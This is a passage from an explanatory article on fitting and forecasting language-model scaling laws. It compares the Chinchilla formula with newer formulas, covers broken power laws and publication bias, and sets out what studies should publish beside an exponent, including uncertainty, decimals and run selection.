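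Direction n adds P/n^p to the loss until the model learns it. A model with N parameters can learn only the first N directions, so the first sum is the loss it can't remove. Each of the K updates removes a fraction of the remaining error in every direction the model can learn, and that fraction is smaller for the less important directions. The second sum is the loss from what the model could learn but hasn't yet. The noise term arises because each update uses a limited batch of text, and it shrinks as the batch grows. The full version also adjusts for the effect of normalization layers on the learning rate.

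The first sum behaves like N^(−(p−1)) when N is large, which is the size term of the Chinchilla formula. The second sum behaves roughly like its data term when the model is large enough. So the Chinchilla formula approximates the new formula without its noise, and the approximation may be good over one range of compute and poor over another.

In the tests on Pythia-type models, the new formula predicted the held-out runs much better than the Chinchilla formula did, although its error on the fitted runs was about three times as large. Choosing the formula with the lower fitting error would therefore have given the worse forecast. We might have expected the new formula's extra constants (up to eight, compared with five for Chinchilla) to make it fit more closely and extrapolate worse.

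It isn't clear how far this result applies to larger models. The largest held-out run used about a fifth of the compute at the top of Delphi's ladder, and the ladder in the first row ended at 6 × 10^16 FLOP, where language models are very small. The models had a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and read 128 tokens at a time. Models of every size also started with the same learning rate. Pearce and Song found that this noticeably changed the exponent for the best model size, so some of the Chinchilla formula's error here may be due to learning-rate tuning.

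The two formulas were also fitted to different data. The fit for the new one included extra runs with varied batch sizes, which the Chinchilla fit left out. If anything, leaving them out helped the Chinchilla formula, which doesn't account for batch size. When Li and Maddison added those runs to its fit, its average error rose from 9.0% to 11.8%.

### A comparison on 112 held-out runs

Videau and colleagues made a broader comparison of formulas using Farseer, an existing grid of 404 runs that range from 1.6 × 10^18 to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. They divided the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all. They then fitted each formula to the lower-compute runs.

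The last column of the table converts the average miss over all 112 runs into compute, again with a slope of 0.05.

| Formula | Constants | Average miss, all 112 runs | Average miss, 10 to 40 tokens per parameter | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 2.34% | 3.47% | 1.59 |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.80% | 1.20% | 1.17 |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.60% | 0.88% | 1.13 |
| Power law with a floor, fitted to each group separately | 3 per group | 0.99% | 0.77% | 1.22 |

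The Chinchilla formula did worst between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the range that includes the well-known Chinchilla recommendation of 20, partly because one set of constants had to cover ratios from 1.8 to 158. The simple power law, fitted separately to each group, had the smallest error in that middle range. A developer who always trains at about the same ratio may therefore not need a better formula.

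Adding constants didn't reliably help, since the nine-constant Farseer formula did worse than the six-constant one. Videau and colleagues suspect this is partly because Farseer is harder to fit. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen and colleagues, 2025), which is based on about 1,000 fitted laws, suggests that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than researchers usually assume. It also advises planning the number of models, their sizes and the length of training together, because all three affect the cost of a reliable estimate.

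The advantage of the Skaling formula is smaller on some other data:

- For seven additional Farseer runs, with models of up to 25 billion parameters, it missed by 2.31% and the Chinchilla formula by 2.46%. The fit included no model larger than 4.5 billion parameters.
- For the largest models among the original Chinchilla runs, with 16.2 billion parameters, it missed by 1.28% and the Chinchilla formula by 1.16%.

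The second result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Maddison's, even though both teams used the Chinchilla runs. Videau and colleagues held out only the largest models and the longest training runs, which is a much easier test than extrapolating across a 50-fold gap in compute, as Li and Maddison did.

The Skaling formula predicted the seven large Farseer runs better when it was fitted to the small L-shaped set of runs (1.51% error) than to the full grid (2.31%), even though the full grid took about ten times as much compute. With only seven runs to predict, such differences may not mean much.

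These runs don't determine the loss floor either. Fitted to the full Farseer grid, the Chinchilla formula gives a floor of 0.45. The Skaling formula has an extra exponent that can account for the same curvature as the floor, and it gives a floor of 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss could actually fall to 0.03.

The two formulas also imply very different ways to split compute between parameters and tokens. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the grid, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula and between 20 and 40 under the Skaling formula. Estimates that don't rely on either formula follow the Skaling trend within the grid, but they also have to be extrapolated to reach that scale. On Videau and colleagues' own grid, the best ratio instead rises as compute grows.

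### When the slope changes

All of these forecasts assume that the law keeps the same form beyond the ladder. A broken power law allows the slope to change. For a single resource x, and leaving out the floor, a law with one break is

L = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

For small x, the bracket is close to 1 and the slope is c₀. The slope starts to change around the point where x^c₁ equals d. Far beyond that point, the slope is c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. The bend is sharper when f is closer to zero.

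Suppose the slope is 0.05 up to about 10^22 FLOP and 0.03 after that, with f = −0.01. If the largest training run used to fit the line is 10^20 FLOP, the bend changes the loss in those runs by no more than one part in a million. A straight line therefore appears to fit those runs perfectly, but its forecast of the loss at 10^25 FLOP is 13% too low. Reaching the predicted loss would take 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much compute.

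A more gradual bend affects the points before it, but the effect may be too small to see. With f = −0.1, the points between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP would depart from a straight line by less than 0.2%, far less than the 1% scatter in the earlier examples. Fitting a broken power law to the same points wouldn't help, because each break adds three constants, and if the break lies beyond the data, very different values of those constants fit equally well.

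Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken power law to several variables at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Unlike an ordinary power law, their formula lets the loss rise again when the learning rate is too high or when a model trains for too long on the same text. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than the other formulas they tested, and include an example that extrapolates about ten times beyond the data in several dimensions at once. However, a more flexible formula can follow a bend only if the bend has already begun within the ladder.

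Some bends come from the measurement. *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)* tested models on mathematical text, and some of the validation documents had near-copies in the training data. The researchers compared the original set of 12,500 passages with three cleaned sets, which left out documents that overlapped with a training document by at least 90%, 75% or 50%. On the original set, the fitted curve bent downwards more at large compute, because the bigger models did better on text they had memorised. A reader who saw only that curve might think that scaling was becoming more effective.

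Benchmark scores can bend even more sharply. Below about 10^21 FLOP, Delphi's models score close to chance on several tests, although the probabilities they give to the correct answers improve steadily. The runs used for the forecast are all below that level, so their scores contain almost no information about when scores will start to rise. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then converts them into scores using models from outside the suite that have already passed the bend.

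### How much the record is worth

Published forecasts are unlikely to be a fair sample of all forecasts, because laboratories have good reason to report correct predictions of a new model's loss and can easily leave wrong ones unpublished. Suppose 20 laboratories make forecasts with a standard error of 2%. About four would be within 0.5% by luck, and if only those four published, the method would look four times as accurate as it is.

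There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers who propose a new formula need a case in which the old one fails. Li and Maddison needed such a case, as did Videau and colleagues. Both teams excluded the held-out runs from their fits, but those runs already existed, so the teams could see how each version of their formula performed before choosing one. Pre-registration removes both problems if teams announce all their forecasts and report all the results. Delphi's forecast is therefore stronger evidence than a single data point would usually be, though it covers only one family of models.

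The 112 held-out runs in Videau and colleagues' test provide much less evidence than 112 separate forecasts would. The runs share a dataset, a training recipe and, for most of the formulas, a single fit. If that fit is too low at the top of the grid, it will probably be too low for many of the runs.

Percentage errors in loss also make every forecast look better, because the loss changes so slowly. If the loss follows a slope of 0.05, a forecast of no improvement at all is only about 11% too high after an eightfold increase in compute. The model-growth study's check at that distance, which missed by 0.03, was therefore not very demanding. Comparing the miss with the improvement that the law predicted is more informative. Under the original Chinchilla fit, the loss falls by about 0.43 nats between the top of Delphi's ladder and its largest run, so a miss of 0.2% is about 1% of the improvement.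 For the Chinchilla formula in Li and Maddison's longest test, the miss was roughly a quarter of the improvement, assuming a slope of 0.05.

For the largest models, the same error in loss also corresponds to a much larger error in compute. At 6 × 10^24 FLOP, where the two Chinchilla fits have slopes of 0.013 and 0.010, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to an error in compute of a factor of 2 to 3. Delphi's largest run used only about a 380th of the compute that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so forecasts for the biggest models would be much less accurate in compute even if they were just as accurate in loss.

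## What should be published beside an exponent?

The most useful thing to publish beside an exponent is a table of the losses it was fitted to, because a reader who has the losses can refit the law and work out most of what the paper leaves out. Few papers include one. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 17 came with scores or model checkpoints, and 19 with analysis code.

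Six of the 51 papers fitted no law. Of the other 45, all but one gave the formula, according to the survey's tables, but 20 didn't state which measure of error the fit minimised, and 25 didn't state where the search for the constants began. Fifteen of the 51 didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. Kaplan and colleagues' paper doesn't state its fitting method, error measure or starting points. When the survey team tried to fit its formula for parameters and data, they kept getting a law that put the best dataset size at a single data point. They blame this partly on the missing details.

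To test how much such details matter, the survey team refitted the recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian and colleagues' runs and some models of their own, changing one choice at a time. On the Chinchilla runs, a search started from the published constants returned nearly the published law, but a search from a full grid of starting points found a fit with lower error. When the team kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under the fitted law was below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP. It was above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A reader who doesn't know which ratios the runs covered can't tell whether such an optimum reflects how the models behave or just which runs were included. The team compared their refits with published laws instead of testing them on larger models, so they measured how much each choice changes the answer, but not which choice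 is best.

A proposed checklist for scaling studies covers the formula, the training, the collection of losses and the fitting. Checklists seem to help a little. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that after language-processing conferences introduced one, reporting rose on 8 of 10 items and then perhaps levelled off, though the later figures come from authors describing their own papers. The scaling checklist is mainly meant to help others repeat a study. Forecasters also need information it doesn't cover, such as the joint uncertainty of the constants.

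### One fit, reported five ways

Suppose a laboratory trains nine models at evenly spaced budgets from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and fits

L = 1.70 + 0.80 × x^(−0.150)

where x is compute in units of 10^20 FLOP. The runs scatter around the curve by 0.02 nats, and the largest has a loss of 2.10. A forecaster wants to know the loss at 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times further on.

| What the laboratory publishes | What the forecaster concludes about 10^25 FLOP |
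|---|---|
| An exponent of 0.15 | The loss falls by 65%, from 2.10 nats to 0.75 |
| The exponent, and the fact that the law has a floor | The reducible loss falls by 65%, which is an unknown number of nats |
| The whole formula | The loss is 1.84 nats |
| The formula and a standard error for each constant | The loss is between 1.63 and 2.05 nats |
| The formula and the joint uncertainty of the constants | The loss is between 1.74 and 1.95 nats |

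The first conclusion is badly wrong, but a reader who mistakes the exponent for the slope of the total loss has nothing to check that conclusion against.

The last two rows are 95% intervals from the usual linear approximation. The standard errors are 0.081 for the floor, 0.088 for the prefactor and 0.014 for the exponent. The estimates of the floor and the exponent have a correlation of 0.98. If the forecaster treats the three errors as independent, the interval is twice as wide as it should be, because it allows for combinations that don't fit the runs, such as a high floor with a low exponent.

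A law with three constants has three pairwise correlations, which fit on one line. Authors who used a bootstrap can instead release a file of the refits, with a full set of constants in each row. Readers can then calculate a forecast from each row and look at the spread, without using the linear approximation.

The difference is even larger when the forecaster works backwards from a target. Using the exponent alone, the forecaster would expect to reach a loss of 1.75 nats with 3.4 times the compute of the largest run. Under the full formula, it takes about a million times as much. The target may even be impossible to reach, since the 95% interval for the floor runs from 1.50 to 1.90 nats.

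### How many decimals?

Suppose one term of a law is B/x^β and the authors print the exponent as β − δ. The reader then calculates

B/x^(β−δ) = (B/x^β) × x^δ

so the rounding error multiplies the term by x^δ, which is about 1 + δ ln x when the change is small. Rounding to two decimals makes δ at most 0.005, and each further decimal divides that limit by ten. The table gives the largest error in the term.

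| Value of x | Two decimals | Three decimals | Four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 (10^25 FLOP, in units of 10^20) | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 10^12 (a trillion tokens) | 15% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 10^25 (compute in single FLOP) | 33% | 2.9% | 0.29% |

To keep the relative error in the term under a small fraction t, the error in the exponent, δ, must be smaller than t/ln x. For a 1% error at a trillion tokens, δ must be under 0.00036, so the exponent needs four decimal places. Chinchilla's data exponent was rounded to two, and the rounding error was close to the largest possible at that precision. The error in the total loss is smaller, in proportion to the term's share of the loss, but any calculation of the best model size or the compute needed magnifies it again.

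Publishing an exponent to four decimals lets a reader redraw the fitted curve, which is useful even when the standard error is 0.014. The standard error describes how well the runs determine the exponent. The prefactor was fitted together with that exact exponent, so rounding one without adjusting the other moves the curve.

Authors can reduce the problem by choosing a unit in the middle of their ladder, as in the invented fit. With x up to 10^5, an exponent given to three decimals keeps the error below 1%. If the laboratory measured compute in single FLOP, the prefactor would be 800 instead of 0.80, and the exponent would need four decimals.

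### What to publish

| Item | What it is for | New training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Size, tokens and compute of every run, including any left out of the fit | Measuring how far the forecast extrapolates | None |
| The formula, its units, and whether the authors fitted the floor or assumed it | Knowing which loss the exponent describes | None |
| Constants with enough decimals for the intended forecast | Redrawing the curve | None |
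| An interval and the method behind it | Comparing it with other studies | None |
| Correlations between the constants, or a file of refits | Calculating a band at any scale | None |
| Variation between seeds | Separating noise from a poor fit | A few repeated runs |
| A forecast with a band at a named scale | Checking the forecast later | None |
| A test on runs left out of the fit | Judging the formula | None, if the authors hold out the largest run |
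| The loss of every run | Trying other formulas | None |

Many of the papers in the survey omit even the first row, the number of data points used to fit each law. The rest used between 4 and several hundred points, and most used fewer than 50.

An exponent's uncertainty should be published with the method used to calculate it, because a bare "±0.014" could be a standard error, half the width of a 95% interval, or the spread across overlapping subsets, which is much too narrow. Authors who use conformal intervals or certified forecast ranges should also state which held-out runs or what tolerance they used.

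Seed variation helps a reader decide whether the formula is right. A straight line that misses the ends of a nine-run ladder by 3% clearly fails if changing the seed moves the loss by only 1%. But *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* cites variation of up to 3.5% between seeds in earlier work, and with that much noise the same misfit would be little evidence against the line.

Just under half of the 51 surveyed papers validated their scaling law, mostly by extrapolating to larger models. A held-out test should report the error of a simple baseline as well as the law's own error. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a baseline that assumed the target model would be no better than the smaller ones had an average error of 18%.

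That study also shows what outsiders can do with raw losses. Its laws are based on records from 485 models. Its authors had to obtain some of these records privately or copy them from figures, and they ask laboratories to release losses from throughout training even when the models stay secret.

### Is this too expensive?

Most of the items in the table need no new training runs, and authors can measure seed variation by repeating a smaller run instead of the largest one. Repeating the invented ladder's middle run five times would add 3.4% to the ladder's compute, whereas repeating the largest run once would add 68%. The smaller model is an imperfect substitute, since *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that some larger models gave erratic results. The paper recommends spending most of the compute budget on more model sizes rather than on repeats, which seems sensible once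 a few repeats have measured the noise.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, offer a more general reply, which is to choose each run by how much it should improve the forecast. Their method starts from a list of possible runs with known costs, and a target scale:

1. Train some of the cheapest runs, about two and a half for each constant in the law.
2. Fit the law from 64 starting points, and group together the fits that make similar forecasts at the target scale.
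3. Measure the uncertainty of the forecast, which is the variance within each group plus the disagreement between groups.
4. For every remaining run, estimate how much its result would reduce that uncertainty, and divide by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4.
5. Train the run with the highest score, refit, and repeat until the budget is gone.

With a power of 0.4, a run that costs ten times as much has to remove about 2.5 times as much uncertainty to get the same score. The method chose too many cheap runs when the power was 1, and it used up small budgets too quickly when there was no penalty for cost.

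The team tested this on 65 laws from eight kinds of scaling study, using existing runs and revealing each run's result only after the method had chosen that run. They scored the forecasts by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average loss of the target runs. The next table shows the scores at the largest budget they tried, 10% of the total for all the runs in six kinds of study and 50% in the other two.

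| Runs used for the fit | Average of eight tasks | Farseer grid | Learning rate and batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | 0.29 | 0.68 | −0.80 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.79 | −0.33 |
| Chosen to reduce forecast variance around one best fit | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Chosen by the full method | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| All available runs | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Most of the gain comes from optimizing for the target scale. An older design that does this but uses only one best fit scores almost as well as the full method.

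Using every run gave worse forecasts than using the chosen ones. The team attribute this to slightly wrong formulas, which make the fit worse near the target when runs far from it are added. Dropping the low-compute runs isn't enough, since forecasts from the half of the runs that used the most compute scored only 0.61 on average.

The savings are real, but they apply to large grids. On the Farseer grid, the method begins with more than 20 runs, although these use only 0.03% of the total budget. It wouldn't cut the budget of a nine-run ladder tenfold. Choosing a run takes about a second of computing, but the previous run must finish training first, which can take much longer. The method also needs an estimate of the noise, and its designers warn that it may fail if the loss changes abruptly beyond the range of the pilot runs.

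Authors who choose their runs this way should publish the order and the selection rule along with the losses, because the usual standard errors don't account for those choices.
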